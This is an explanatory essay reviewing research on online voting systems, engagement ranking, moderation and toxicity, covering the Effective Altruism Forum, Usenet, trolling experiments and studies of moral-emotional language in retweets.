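Under the vote score, a post gains from provocation only if the people it provokes mostly agree with it, for instance because it attacks someone the community already dislikes. If the second post had offended most of its voters and received 35 upvotes and 65 downvotes, its score would be −30, and a higher turnout would lower it further. Under total reactions, a post gains from provocation no matter whom it angers.

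The Wilson bound reverses the result here, but it doesn't solve the turnout problem, because 970 of the thoughtful post's viewers and 900 of the other post's viewers didn't vote. The bound also gives posts lower scores when voters disagree about them, so it may rank a painful but necessary question below a pleasant post that nobody minded.

### The Effective Altruism Forum

The Effective Altruism Forum is a discussion site for a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. Its members specialise in subjects such as global health, farm animals or the risks of AI. Early in 2023, two of the site's staff argued that its voting system overrated some topics. The ten highest-scoring posts in 2022 were all about the effective altruism community itself, although community posts received less than a third of the points members gave that year.

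The staff attributed this to overlapping audiences. A post on animal welfare mainly interests people who work on animal welfare, while nearly everyone is a little interested in a post about how the movement is doing and feels qualified to vote on it. Since most votes are upvotes, more voters usually means a higher score and a longer stay on the front page.

They compared this to *bikeshedding*, a term from C. Northcote Parkinson's story of a committee that approves a nuclear reactor in minutes and then argues at length about a bicycle shed, because everyone understands sheds. One of the two, who posts as Lizka, commented that a post saying "I dislike the font, do you?" will often get more engagement than one that goes through five studies on fonts and dyslexia and gives reasons to doubt them.

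Several members replied that scores should measure broad appeal. One wrote that general readers can rely on a high score to mean that a post is interesting and accessible, and that scores would be less useful if the top posts were long technical treatises. This member thought it was too much to expect votes to measure importance, since most voters can't assess specialist work, and added that the system misses good niche posts but seldom promotes bad ones. Another member asked what entitled the staff to decide which posts were more important. A third feared that talk of bikeshedding could shut down debates, especially ones newcomers wanted to have.

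Lizka answered that the argument didn't depend on community posts being less important, because whatever members care about, the easy questions within a topic will draw more attention than the hard ones. She thought scores were mainly for ordering the front page, so they had to reflect how useful a post would be to read.

Her critics are right about a reader with general interests. But a single list ranked by total score gives specialists the posts everybody finds fairly interesting, and pushes down the ones a few of them would find most useful. Another member preferred ten excellent posts, only three of them relevant to the reader, to ten mediocre posts that were all relevant.

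Some members blamed the way the forum calculated scores. One noted that, if every vote had equal weight, a post with 50 upvotes and 30 downvotes scored the same as one with 20 upvotes and no downvotes. This member suggested building the percentage of upvotes into the score, much as the Wilson bound does. At least one member voted deliberately rather than in reaction to provocation. This person mostly read community posts because they took less energy, but gave nearly all of their upvotes to technical ones, hoping to nudge themselves and others towards better reading. Ranking the feed by this person's clicks or reading time would have favoured community posts instead.

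### What the forum changed

The staff kept the voting system and changed where posts appeared. They had already let members filter topics, but few people changed the settings. In June 2022 they had also given community posts less weight for new and logged-out visitors. On 10 February 2023, *"Community" posts have their own section, subforums are closing, and more* (Lizka, Phadke and Clifford, 2023) announced a test that moved these posts from the main list to a separate section further down the front page.

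The staff judged the test a success and kept the section. Lizka, Stenlund and colleagues (2023) report in *Design changes & the community section (Forum update March 2023)* that feedback was overwhelmingly positive. Of 45 survey responses, 73 per cent rated the change above the midpoint of a seven-point scale. Engagement with community posts fell by 8 per cent, while engagement with the whole forum fell by 7 per cent from the previous month.

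Those two figures give little evidence that the section moved attention from one kind of post to another, since community posts lost barely more than the site as a whole. One commenter pointed out that before-and-after numbers can't show what caused a change. The months before the test had also been unusual, because the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 had drawn crowds to the forum. FTX's founder was a major donor to the movement. Another commenter noted that members said they liked spending less time on posts they regretted reading, yet the time they spent on those posts had apparently not gone down much. Lizka and colleagues described the section as a "bandaid" and decided to collapse it by default, so that visitors had to click to see its posts.

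That summer Lizka compared posts she had picked for the forum's newsletter, which roughly controlled for quality as she judged it. Leaving out the few she had put at the top, community posts averaged about 100 points and the others about 80. The gap was modest, but there were no figures from before the change to compare it with. Because the section changed where posts appeared and not how they were scored, authors could still expect more points for writing about the community, as one member had warned.

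The new arrangement also meant that somebody had to decide what counted as a community post. In *The 'community' tag is problematic*, Arepo (2025) listed eighteen recent posts and challenged readers to guess which ones had the label. A retrospective on a conference in Santiago had it, but a reflection on one in London did not. Arepo complained that ordinary members couldn't add or remove the label on other people's posts, and worried that staff might favour themselves and their supporters. Letting members decide would bring back the original difficulty because, as someone replied, people would be less likely to label posts they liked. Lizka, who had by then left the team, agreed that the boundary was fuzzy and that this was a non-trivial problem, but still thought the section was probably a good thing.

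On balance, the forum's experience supports the explanation of the problem more than the solution. Broad topics did dominate the top scores, and many members wanted relief from them. It is much less clear that the separate section got specialist posts more readers.

### A model of likes, shares and visibility

Graham and the forum's staff both described how a bias among voters might decide what everyone else sees, but neither worked out how far the process would go. *Ranking for engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2026) works this out with a mathematical model of a site that ranks news by clicks, likes and shares.

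Readers in the model want to know some fact, such as the net benefit of a vaccine, which the model represents as a point on a line. Each reader has a private view of its value, and each news item reports a value for it. These views and reported values follow a bell curve around the truth, so most are fairly close to it. Before clicking, readers can see only which side of a dividing point an item falls on. Most readers prefer items from their own side, and all readers are more likely to click on items near the top of the list.

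After clicking, a reader may "highlight" the item, which stands for liking or sharing it. Readers highlight only items within half a standard deviation of their own view, and some never highlight anything. The crucial assumption is that people with more extreme views are more likely to be active. In the simplest version of the formula, the probability that a reader $d$ standard deviations from the dividing line is active is

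$$p_A = 1 - e^{-d^2/2}$$

A reader exactly on the line never highlights anything. The probability of highlighting is 39 per cent at one standard deviation from the line and 86 per cent at two. But there are fewer readers further out, so if the line runs through the middle of opinion, active readers are most common about 1.2 standard deviations from it on either side. The items that gain most are therefore some way from the truth, but not the most extreme available.

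The site adds 1 to an item's popularity for each click and a further $\eta$ if the reader also highlights it. It then sorts the items by popularity and shows the list to the next reader. In the long run, the clicks that go to items reporting a value $y$ are roughly proportional to

$$(1 + \eta \cdot \mu_H(y)) \cdot f(y)$$

Here $f(y)$ is the supply of items at $y$, and $\mu_H(y)$ is the expected amount of highlighting that such an item gets from the people who click on it. If $\eta$ is zero, highlights don't affect the ranking, and clicks follow the supply of items, which peaks at the truth. As $\eta$ grows, highlights affect the ranking more, and clicks develop two peaks, one on each side of the truth. Active readers highlight the items they agree with, which moves those items up the ranking. Less committed readers find them at the top and click on them, and the new clicks help to keep them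 there.

Germano and colleagues proved that raising $\eta$ increases engagement, misinformation and polarization. The proof approximates how popularity turns into rank, and their simulations support the approximation. They define misinformation as the average distance between the truth and the items people click on. Polarization is the distance between what the two sides read, so it differs from affective polarization, which concerns feelings. When they raised $\eta$ from 0 to 100 in a simulation, misinformation rose from 2.4 to 3.6 and polarization from 1.8 to 2.8. Misinformation rises even though nobody in the model tries to mislead anyone and the supply of items doesn't change. Accurate items lose readers because the people who agree with them seldom press the button.

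Personalised rankings, which give each side its own list and give less weight to the other side's clicks, raise engagement and polarization further. Misinformation stays about the same, because readers mostly replace items that are wrong in the other side's direction with items that are equally wrong in their own side's direction.

Facebook provides a real example of a higher $\eta$. In January 2018 it began to give more weight to shares and reactions and less to news that people read without sharing or discussing. The company wanted to encourage what it called "meaningful social interactions".

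The harmful result disappears if every reader is equally likely to highlight. Most readers have views close to the truth, so most highlights then go to accurate items, and a higher $\eta$ directs more clicks to them. Misinformation and polarization both fall, while engagement still rises. The same formula can therefore have the effects that defenders of voting hope for or those that critics fear, depending on which readers highlight.

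Germano and colleagues think that political news fits the harmful case. They cite a study by Bakshy and colleagues of more than 10 million American Facebook users, in which shares of stories about politics and world affairs clustered towards the two ideological extremes, while shares of sport and entertainment did not. They expect the benign case to apply to things like hotel reviews and non-political Reddit communities. These are plausible illustrations, but they don't test the argument.

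The prediction about misinformation also depends on the model's assumption that the truth is always at the centre of opinion. On questions where most people are mistaken, a committed minority may be closest to the facts, and its extra likes would then help accurate items. Germano and colleagues acknowledge the related limit that their results may change if the dividing line between the two sides is far from the truth.

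The model also has no downvotes, so moderate readers who dislike an item can only not upvote it. On a forum with downvotes, they could push it back down the ranking if they cared enough to vote.

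## The view that decline comes from people rather than vote buttons

People complained about declining online communities before vote buttons existed. Usenet, a worldwide network of discussion groups, had no likes, vote scores or ranked feeds. Until the early 1990s, most of its users were computer professionals, hobbyists and students. Every September a new class of North American students gained access and annoyed the regulars for a few weeks, until they learned the customs or lost interest. In late 1993, commercial internet providers began to offer Usenet to the public, and in March 1994 AOL opened it to its customers. Newcomers then arrived all year. In January 1994 a user named David Fischer called September 1993 "the September that never ended", and people still call the change Eternal September.

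The argument depends on how fast newcomers arrive. In a group of 1,000 regulars where a newcomer needs three months to learn the customs, if 50 people join each month, about 150 are still learning at any time, and the regulars outnumber them nearly seven to one. If 1,000 join each month, 3,000 are still learning. Most of what a newcomer reads then comes from other newcomers, so learning slows down.

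Usenet's history shows that users can come to see a community as worse without any change in how it ranks posts. It is weaker evidence that the discussion actually got worse, because the accounts come mainly from early users who disliked the newcomers.

### Good members leave first

In *Well-Kept Gardens Die By Pacifism* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, argued that a few bad posters could ruin a community even without a large influx of newcomers. In his account, one fool joins and the discussion gets slightly worse. The damage is greater if the fool posts a lot, or is just articulate enough that others feel obliged to reply. Established members stay, but the community attracts fewer good newcomers. When a second fool arrives, the two start talking to each other, and the members with the highest standards and the best alternatives leave.

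An invented example shows how quickly this can happen. Four members write posts of quality 9, 8, 7 and 6, and each will stay as long as the average post is no more than two points below their own. The average is 7.5, so everyone stays. A newcomer whose posts rate 3 lowers the average to 6.6. The best member leaves, which lowers the average to 6, and no one else leaves. If a second such newcomer arrives, the average drops to 5.4 and the member at 8 leaves. That lowers it to 4.75, and the member at 7 leaves too, leaving only one of the original four.

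Yudkowsky thinks moderators usually act too late, because removing somebody feels like censorship and people instinctively resist leaders who gather power. Academics in particular, he argues, forget that fees and grades keep troublemakers out of their discussions. He wrote from experience and offered no data. He urged LessWrong's readers to downvote more, and the communities he had watched decay relied on moderators and had no karma. He bet that when readers wanted to downvote a comment but hesitated, the comment was bad nine times out of ten. On this view a downvote is a small act of moderation, so someone can blame a community's decline on its members and still want vote buttons.

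The blogger Jake Seliger is less hopeful about moderators. In *The moderator problem*, he argues that a small community's first moderators are enthusiasts, but the unpaid work becomes more burdensome as the community grows, and many quit when their lives change. Those who remain or volunteer later are too often "people with axes to grind" or petty tyrants. Good contributors also leave to write their own blogs, and strict rules against self-promotion give them another reason to go. One of his readers suggested paying moderators, but another replied that a small payment would reward the existing misfits without attracting anyone better.

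If both writers are right, a growing community needs firmer moderation just as suitable moderators become harder to find. But Seliger offers no data either, and he concedes that forums without moderators are unusable. His argument also assumes that moderators nominate themselves and stay for years. Slashdot's temporary moderators did neither, and other volunteers approved most of their decisions. A site may therefore end up with bad moderators because of how it recruits them.

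### Three decades of toxic comments

If vote buttons and ranked feeds had made discussion much ruder, Usenet should have been politer than the sites that came after it. In *Persistent interaction patterns across social media platforms and over time*, Avalle, Di Marco and colleagues (2024) compared about 500 million comments from eight platforms over 34 years. They counted a comment as toxic if a classifier scored it above 0.6 out of 1. The table gives the range across the topics they sampled on each platform.

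| Platform | Years covered | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|
| Usenet | 1989–2005 | 5–9% |
| YouTube | 2006–2022 | 4–7% |
| Facebook | 2009–2017 | 4–6% |
| Twitter | 2010–2023 | 7–8% |
| Voat | 2013–2020 | 10–19% |
| Gab | 2016–2018 | 13% |
| Telegram | 2017–2022 | 2–12% |
| Reddit | 2018–2022 | 1–9% |

Usenet had no votes, and its toxicity falls within the usual range. About 9 per cent of comments were toxic both in its news group and on Reddit's r/news, which has votes. Voat copied Reddit's design, including votes, but had far looser moderation and different users, and 19 per cent of the comments in its news section were toxic. On almost every platform, longer conversations were more toxic, though toxicity didn't generally rise as a conversation went on. Among comments above the toxicity threshold, more toxic ones didn't get more likes or upvotes.

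This is fairly good evidence that discussion can be rude without vote buttons. It is much weaker evidence that communities decline because their membership changes. Avalle and colleagues pooled each Usenet group's comments across the years, so their figures can't show whether anything changed in September 1993. They also found that most active users had written at least one toxic comment, while extremely toxic users made up between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000. They concluded that human behaviour is much the same everywhere. If so, a community can't expect to solve the problem by choosing better people. The comparison also provides little evidence about whether comments were informative.

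*Tracking Patterns in Toxicity and Antisocial Behavior Over User Lifetimes* (Blumer and Kleinberg, 2024) comes closer to testing whether newcomers learn. It followed users through nearly 500 million comments on Reddit and Wikipedia over 14 years. Before 2013, users tended to become less toxic the longer they stayed, as the story of Eternal September would predict. After 2013, they tended to become more toxic. This reversal happened on both sites, and Wikipedia's discussion pages have no vote buttons, so Reddit's voting can't fully explain it. But the later pattern is also hard to blame on newcomers, because experienced users were the ones getting worse.

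On Reddit, the most active users were the most toxic as a group, while on Wikipedia the least active users were. Limiting prolific posters might therefore reduce toxicity in one community but not in another.

### The same people online and offline

A stronger form of the argument is that hostile people bring their hostility with them. *The Psychology of Online Political Hostility* (Bor and Petersen, 2021) tested three reasons why political discussion might seem nastier online: the internet might change how people behave, attract hostile people, or distort what others perceive. Its eight studies, with 8,434 participants, found no support for the first explanation and only limited support for the second. The hostile participants were mostly people with a strong drive for status, and they were just as hostile face to face.

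In four surveys in the United States and Denmark, Bor and Petersen asked people how often they had been hostile in political discussions, for example by making comments that others could take as offensive. Hostility online and offline correlated at between 0.80 and 0.89. For people who were never hostile offline, the fitted online score was no more than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is evidence against the view that the internet turns peaceful people into hostile ones, because these people should then have reported at least some hostility online.

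The surveys also suggest that the internet seems worse because people see more strangers being insulted there. Danish respondents' scores for seeing strangers insulted were 0.21 higher online than offline on the same kind of scale, but their scores for being insulted themselves were only about 0.04 higher. In the American sample the differences were 0.06 and 0.02. Thousands of people may see an insult in a comment section that only a handful would hear at a dinner table.

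Self-reports are a weakness, since someone who admits to rudeness in one answer may be readier to admit it in the next. *The offline roots of online hostility* (Rasmussen, Bor and Petersen, 2024) is less open to this objection because it linked Danish users' tweets to official records. People who wrote more hostile tweets had more criminal verdicts. *Social media users experience more political hostility...* (Bor, Marie and colleagues, 2026) extended the survey result beyond the West with 15,202 respondents in 30 countries. In every country, those who were hostile online tended to be hostile offline. People in less democratic and less equal countries reported more online hostility, which is hard to attribute to the platforms because they operate in much the same way around the world.

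*Political engagement and online political hostility among American X/Twitter users* (Rasmussen, Osmundsen and Petersen, 2026) combined surveys with 9.25 million posts from 2019 to early 2021. It found that more hostile users tended to be more interested in politics, know more about it, post more often and have more followers, so hostile users aren't necessarily ignorant newcomers. This fits the view that a community's tone depends on who posts most, but it doesn't rule out the platform's influence. Hostile people might have gained followers because they posted more, because readers enjoyed the hostility, or because Twitter's ranking showed their posts to more people. If these people differ online mainly in how visible they are, the ranking could still matter a great deal.

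### A platform of simulated users

In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) built a small artificial platform with 500 users played by a language model. They based each user on a respondent to an American election survey, using traits such as party, age and religion, and had the model add details such as hobbies. At each of 10,000 steps, a randomly chosen user could write a post about a news story, repost something or follow someone. Users could not like, reply to or downvote posts.

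The simulation produced three familiar problems. Users mostly followed people from their own political side, and the published index implies that about 92 per cent of follows stayed within it. The top tenth of users had 75 to 80 per cent of all followers, and a tenth of posts received 90 per cent of the reposts. The simulation also amplified extreme voices slightly, since more partisan users tended to have more followers, but the correlation was only 0.11, so partisanship accounted for about 1 per cent of the variation in follower numbers.

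Larooij and Törnberg conclude that such problems can arise without a recommendation algorithm, but their basic platform did have a simple one. Each timeline held ten posts, five from accounts the user followed and five from strangers, and the platform favoured strangers' posts that already had many reposts. The researchers then tried six changes, in more extreme versions than a real company would probably adopt.

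| Change | Main result |
|---|---|
| Show strangers' posts in reverse-chronological order | Attention much less concentrated, but a stronger link between partisanship and influence |
| Favour posts with few reposts | Attention somewhat less concentrated |
| Favour posts from the other party | Little effect |
| Favour posts that score well for empathy and reasoning | Weaker link between partisanship and influence, slightly more follows across party lines, slightly more concentrated attention |
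| Hide follower and repost counts | More following and reposting, little else |
| Hide users' biographies | Little effect |

The first change cut the most popular user's average follower count from 203 to 56. Ranking therefore strongly affected how concentrated attention became, even though the kind of user stayed the same. The separation into political camps persisted through every change. Larooij and Törnberg attribute it to reposts, which introduce users to new people to follow, so partisan reposting builds a partisan network. On that explanation, the fault lies in the design of reposting and following. Changes in membership played no part, because nobody joined or left.

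The simulation can show that a few simple actions are enough to produce these patterns, but not that they cause them on real sites. A language model told to play a Republican or a Democrat may reproduce a stereotype it learned from real social media, in which case part of the result would come from the training data rather than the simulated actions. The basic findings held with two other models, but those could have the same bias. Larooij and Törnberg call the model a black box and treat their results as a starting point.

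Later work gives limited reassurance. In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) added news posts to simulated feeds, and the effect went in the same direction as in a field experiment with people. Moving the added posts to the top of the feed increased engagement with news about sevenfold, but they had no human result for comparison, and real people may be less sensitive to position. Li and colleagues recommend using simulations to choose what to test on people, which seems about right.

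### When ordinary people troll

The main evidence against blaming a hostile minority is an experiment in *Anyone Can Become a Troll* (Cheng, Bernstein and colleagues, 2017). The paper defines trolling broadly, to include insults, swearing and irrelevant remarks. The researchers paid 667 Americans to take a quiz and then comment on an article that urged women to vote for Hillary Clinton. Half got an easy quiz, while the others got a very hard one and were told they had done much worse than average. Some participants saw three civil comments at the top of the article's discussion, and others saw three hostile ones. Two raters who didn't know which group each participant was in then decided which of the new comments were trolling.

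| | Civil earlier comments | Hostile earlier comments |
|---|---|---|
| Easy quiz | 35% trolling | 47% |
| Hard quiz | 49% | 68% |

Participants were assigned quizzes and comments at random, so differences in personality can't explain the rise in trolling from 35 to 68 per cent. Even the 35 per cent rate is very high, probably because the definition of trolling was broad and everyone had to comment, under a random username. The experiment is better evidence that mood and earlier comments affect trolling than of how often people troll.

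Cheng and colleagues found a similar pattern in 16.5 million comments on CNN's website from 2012 and 2013. Users with no earlier offences wrote 26 per cent of the comments that other readers flagged for breaking the rules. When none of the first four comments in an exchange had been flagged, a fifth comment by someone new to the exchange had a 2 per cent chance of being flagged. When all four had been flagged, the chance was 49 per cent. Some topics attract both angry people and angry comments, so imitation doesn't explain the whole gap. A smaller difference remained between exchanges under the same article. Later comments were flagged 9.6 per cent of the time when the opening comment had been flagged and 5.9 per cent of the time when it hadn't.

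The researchers also tested what best predicts trolling. Given one flagged and one unflagged comment, a model that used only information about the preceding comments identified the flagged one 74 per cent of the time. A model that used only the author's identity was right 66 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The comparison somewhat understates the importance of individuals, because the researchers had removed users whom CNN had banned.

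All of this is compatible with Yudkowsky's advice to act early. If hostility spreads from comment to comment, one persistent troll can spoil a discussion before any good member leaves, and removing the first hostile comment helps no matter who wrote it. But the experiment undermines the hope that banning a few bad people would be enough. It also makes ranking relevant, because on a site that sorts comments by votes, the votes affect which comments people read before they write their own.

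### Changing the mechanism but keeping the users

To separate the two explanations, a site would have to change its buttons or ranking while keeping the same users. If quality depends on who the members are, those users should go on writing much as before. If it depends on the buttons or ranking, their posts should change. A forum that adds a like button for its existing members comes close to this test.

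The opposite test would keep the voting mechanism and change the people. When Reddit banned a conspiracy-theory community and another devoted to mocking fat people, many members regrouped on Voat, which had similar voting. *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming* reports that the average share of toxic comments rose after the move, from 21 to 30 per cent in the conspiracy community and from 29 to 36 per cent in the other. Since the voting was similar and some of the people were the same, neither obviously explains the rise. Looser moderation or anger about the ban might explain it, as might the fact that only the most committed members moved.

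A before-and-after comparison also needs a control group. Rasmussen and Petersen (2023), in *The event-driven nature of online political hostility*, found that events outside Twitter drove every major shift in hostility there during the 2020 American election year, and that divisive events drew in users who weren't previously inclined to hostility. If a site changed its vote buttons in the same week as such an event, its operators could easily mistake the event's effect for the effect of the buttons.

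A platform can randomly give half its users a different feed and compare them with the rest. This controls for outside events, because both groups live through the same news. But the people given the new feed still write for, and earn likes from, an audience whose feeds mostly haven't changed. The experiment can show how a new ranking affects the posts people see and how they respond, but it may miss changes in a community's customs that would appear only if everyone switched together.

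## Whether provocative posts earn more approval

If strong feeling drives people to vote, posts with angry or emotional wording should get more reactions than other posts. Researchers have tested this mostly on Twitter and Facebook, where people can like, share and reply but can't downvote. Their studies show fairly directly whether provocation attracts reactions, but they are weaker evidence of whether it earns approval.

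### Moral-emotional words

The best-known estimate comes from Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017), in *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*. They collected 563,312 messages about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change, and used word lists to count three kinds of words in each: moral words, emotional words, and words that are both, such as "kill", "protest" and "compassion". They then fitted a model of roughly this form:

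$$\log(\text{expected retweets}) = a + b_1 M + b_2 E + b_3 D + \text{controls}$$

Here $M$, $E$ and $D$ are the numbers of moral, emotional and moral-emotional words. The controls include the author's follower count and whether the tweet has a link or picture. Each extra moral-emotional word multiplies expected retweets by $e^{b_3}$, which Brady and colleagues estimate at about 1.20. A tweet that would get 10 retweets with no such words should get 12 with one and about 17 with three.

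They called this pattern *moral contagion*. It covers more than moral outrage, since "compassion" counts as much as "kill".

In *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021) reproduced the result from the original data, then looked for it in six other collections of tweets. The table shows the factor for each extra word, with its 95 per cent interval. An interval that includes 1 is compatible with no effect.

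| Topic | Tweets | Each moral-emotional word | Each letter X, Y or Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | 172,697 | 1.15 (1.11–1.18) | 1.08 (1.07–1.08) |
| #MeToo | 151,035 | 0.91 (0.88–0.95) | 1.13 (1.12–1.15) |
| Mueller report | 39,068 | 1.28 (1.16–1.42) | 1.12 (1.10–1.14) |
| 2016 US election | 8,233 | 1.02 (0.98–1.06) | 1.01 (1.00–1.03) |
| Brexit result | 5,660 | 0.89 (0.72–1.13) | 1.00 (0.95–1.06) |
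| Women's March | 3,778 | 1.01 (0.77–1.38) | 0.89 (0.82–0.96) |

Moral-emotional words predicted more retweets in only two of the six collections. Burton and colleagues were able to add the original controls for those two. With the controls, the effect held for the Mueller report (1.27) but disappeared for COVID-19 (1.01).

Some of the failures are stronger evidence than others. The Women's March sample is so small that its interval also includes the original estimate of 1.20. The election tweets had all passed 1,000 retweets before anyone collected them, so they can't show what separates popular tweets from ignored ones. The #MeToo result is harder to dismiss, because the sample is large and each moral-emotional word predicted 9 per cent fewer retweets.

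The last column shows a deliberately absurd test, in which Burton and colleagues counted the letters X, Y and Z in each tweet. A higher count predicted more retweets in four of the six collections. In five of the six, the letter count fitted the data better than the count of moral-emotional words when each was used alone. Longer tweets tend to contain more of everything, which might explain part of this, but the test shows that a correlation in so much data can be statistically clear and still mean nothing.

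Burton and colleagues also analysed their three largest collections in dozens of defensible ways, changing the controls and sometimes dropping the 10, 100 or 1,000 most shared tweets. Depending on these choices and the topic, moral-emotional words had a positive effect, a negative effect or no clear effect. They noted that laboratory work seems to support moral contagion, and they did not conclude that it is unreal.

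In 2025 two of the five original researchers, Brady and Van Bavel, answered with a larger study written with two new colleagues. Brady, Rathje and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks*, preregistered their replication, which means they committed to a plan of analysis in advance. With 849,266 new messages, they got a factor of 1.15. They then pooled all the available evidence, 27 studies from five laboratories with 4.8 million observations in total, and got 1.12, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.06 to 1.19. (Some copies of the abstract give 1.13.)

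So the association probably exists on average but is smaller than the first estimate. For a tweet that would otherwise get 10 retweets, one more moral-emotional word goes with about one more retweet. The interval covers only the average across studies, and the spread between topics is much wider, as #MeToo shows. Pooling also can't remove a bias that the observational studies share, which was Burton and colleagues' main worry.

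### Problems with counting words

Word lists miss context, more so on some topics than others. Burton and colleagues checked the lists against tweets that people had labelled as moral or not. Given one tweet of each kind about #MeToo, a model using the lists would pick the moral one about 83 per cent of the time. For a collection of hate speech, the figure was 52 per cent, little better than chance.

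*Revisiting Moral Contagion Theory in Social Media Data* (Cheng, Rice and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed all nine collections, three from the original study and six from Burton and colleagues, using a language model instead of the word lists. Moral framing now predicted more retweets in seven of the nine. The factor rose from 0.91 to 1.92 for #MeToo and reached 3.73 for gun control.

These figures are not better estimates of the original effect, because the language model measured moral framing in general, not words that are both moral and emotional. It was also only slightly more accurate than the word lists, matching human labels of whether a tweet was moral 72 per cent of the time, compared with 68 to 70 per cent for two standard lists. Such a small gain seems unlikely to explain why some effects tripled. The model may have picked up something else associated with retweets, such as a tweet's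 subject. The work is still in progress, but it shows that the choice of measure can reverse the sign of a result.

Some of the disagreement may reflect real differences between topics. *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events* found that on Chinese social media, moral-emotional language spread widely when people framed an issue as a matter of individual behaviour. The effect weakened or reversed on questions of how institutions govern. Ordinary users also gained more from emotional language than verified or institutional accounts did.

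### Words about the other side

Mentioning political opponents predicts sharing much better than moral-emotional language does. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, analysed 2.7 million posts by American news organisations and members of Congress. They counted words that refer to either side, such as "Republicans", "left-wing" or the names of well-known politicians. The table gives the factor by which shares or retweets changed with each extra word.

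| Accounts | Site | Word about the other side | Word about their own side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal news media | Twitter | 1.46 | 1.10 |
| Liberal news media | Facebook | 1.57 | 1.00 |
| Conservative news media | Twitter | 1.29 | 1.23 |
| Conservative news media | Facebook | 1.35 | 1.37 |
| Democrats in Congress | Twitter | 2.13 | 0.75 |
| Democrats in Congress | Facebook | 1.58 | 1.02 |
| Republicans in Congress | Twitter | 2.80 | 0.85 |
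| Republicans in Congress | Facebook | 1.65 | 1.20 |

Each word about the other side was associated with an average increase in engagement of 67 per cent, compared with only 5 to 17 per cent for each moral-emotional word. Conservative news pages on Facebook were an exception, because words about their own side were associated with just as large an increase as words about the other side.

On the Facebook pages of news media, words about the other side increased "angry" and "haha" reactions more than shares. On liberal pages, each such word multiplied "angry" reactions by 3.33, "haha" reactions by 2.92 and shares by 1.57. On conservative pages, the figures were 1.83, 2.47 and 1.35. Words about a page's own side were associated with "love" reactions instead. Rathje and colleagues list shares, comments, "haha" and "angry" reactions as the responses that words about the other side strongly predicted,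 but do not list plain likes.

An angry reaction is ambiguous, so it doesn't necessarily show that a post got attention without approval. Someone who follows a liberal news page and clicks "angry" under a story about a Republican's lie is probably angry with the politician and glad that the page ran the story. On a forum with votes, the same person would probably upvote it. Most people who follow a partisan account share its politics, so attacking outsiders can win approval as well as attention.

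The word count also measures mentions, not hostility. One of the most popular liberal posts, with 82,886 shares, announced that President Trump had been impeached. People would have shared that news however it was worded. The many angry reactions suggest that many of the other posts were hostile, or at least reported things that made readers angry, but the study didn't measure attacks directly.

Events can also change which posts people reward. *Ingroup solidarity drives social media engagement after political crises* looked at partisan accounts in July 2024, after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and after Joe Biden withdrew from the presidential race. Hostility towards the other side was normally the best predictor of engagement, but messages of solidarity became significantly better predictors immediately after these events.

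### Topic and author as rival explanations

In all of these studies, people chose their own words, so a post's wording varied with its subject and author. Either of those could be the real reason people shared it.

Suppose a politician posts ten times about a shooting and ten times about flood relief. Each post about the shooting gets 100 shares and each post about flood relief gets 20, whatever the wording. The politician uses the word "evil" in eight posts about the shooting and two about flood relief. The posts with the word average 84 shares and the posts without it average 36. The word seems to more than double shares, although it has no effect.

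Studying one topic at a time, as Brady and colleagues did, helps only partly. A collection of tweets about gun control still includes both tweets about massacres and tweets about committee hearings. Differences between authors cause a similar problem. Someone who writes angrily may have unusually loyal followers who share everything, and controlling for the number of followers doesn't account for their loyalty. Rathje and colleagues repeated their analysis for news media while allowing for the fact that posts from one account resemble each other. That gives a more accurate margin of error, but it doesn't remove the bias caused by differences between authors.

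Share counts also depend on how many people the site showed a post to, so part of any effect may come from the ranking. Bias can hide a real effect as well as create a false one, so the #MeToo result doesn't prove that moral language puts people off.

### Experiments with provocative material

Experiments avoid the problem by randomly assigning what people see. In a series of experiments, Brady and Van Bavel (2025) found that moral-emotional language made people more willing to share political messages. Sharing such a message also made a person look more committed to their own side, but people on the other side saw them as less open-minded and less worth talking to. People may therefore share these messages to look committed, which has little to do with whether the messages are informative. But the experiments measured what people said they would share, which may differ from what they actually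 share in their feeds.

In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (2025), Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues hid toxic posts from some social media users and measured how much these people then used the sites. Hiding the posts lowered engagement, so toxicity must have been raising it. This is better evidence of cause than any word count, but the experiment measured use rather than approval. People may follow a quarrel to the end, and even join in, while thinking it's a waste of time.

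In *The Influence of the Vocal Few*, Donati and Song (2026) varied the comments shown under the same Facebook post. Working with Color of Change, an American racial justice organisation, they first showed its advertisements to about 135,000 Facebook users to collect real comments. They then showed one post about environmental justice to roughly a million other people, randomly varying whether it appeared with no comments, two supportive comments, two opposing comments or one of each. Software hid new comments as they arrived, so later viewers saw only the ones the researchers had picked.

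| Action | Without comments | With opposing comments |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the post or its comments | 0.254% of viewers | 0.302% |
| Reacting, commenting or sharing | 0.020% | 0.029% |
| Clicking the link | 0.228% | 0.262% |

The middle row shows a rise of about 43 per cent and the last row a rise of about 15 per cent. Supportive comments led just as many people to open the post as opposing comments did, which makes sense because Facebook doesn't show comments under an advertisement until someone opens it. But supportive comments had no clear effect on reactions or link clicks. The opposing comments were no more toxic than the supportive ones according to a classifier, so disagreement rather than rudeness seems to have made the difference.

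The 43 per cent increase was small in absolute terms. Each version of the post reached about 264,000 people, and roughly 77 reacted instead of 53. With so few reactions, the exact size of the effect is uncertain, although the difference between opposing and supportive comments remained significant under a stricter statistical test.

Nearly all of the extra reactions supported the post. Donati and Song suggest that the attacks may have moved sympathisers to speak up, or that opponents may have felt less need to comment because somebody had already made their point. Because the provocation came from the commenters and the approval went to the post they attacked, the experiment shows that visible conflict attracts reactions, but not that people approve of provocative posts.

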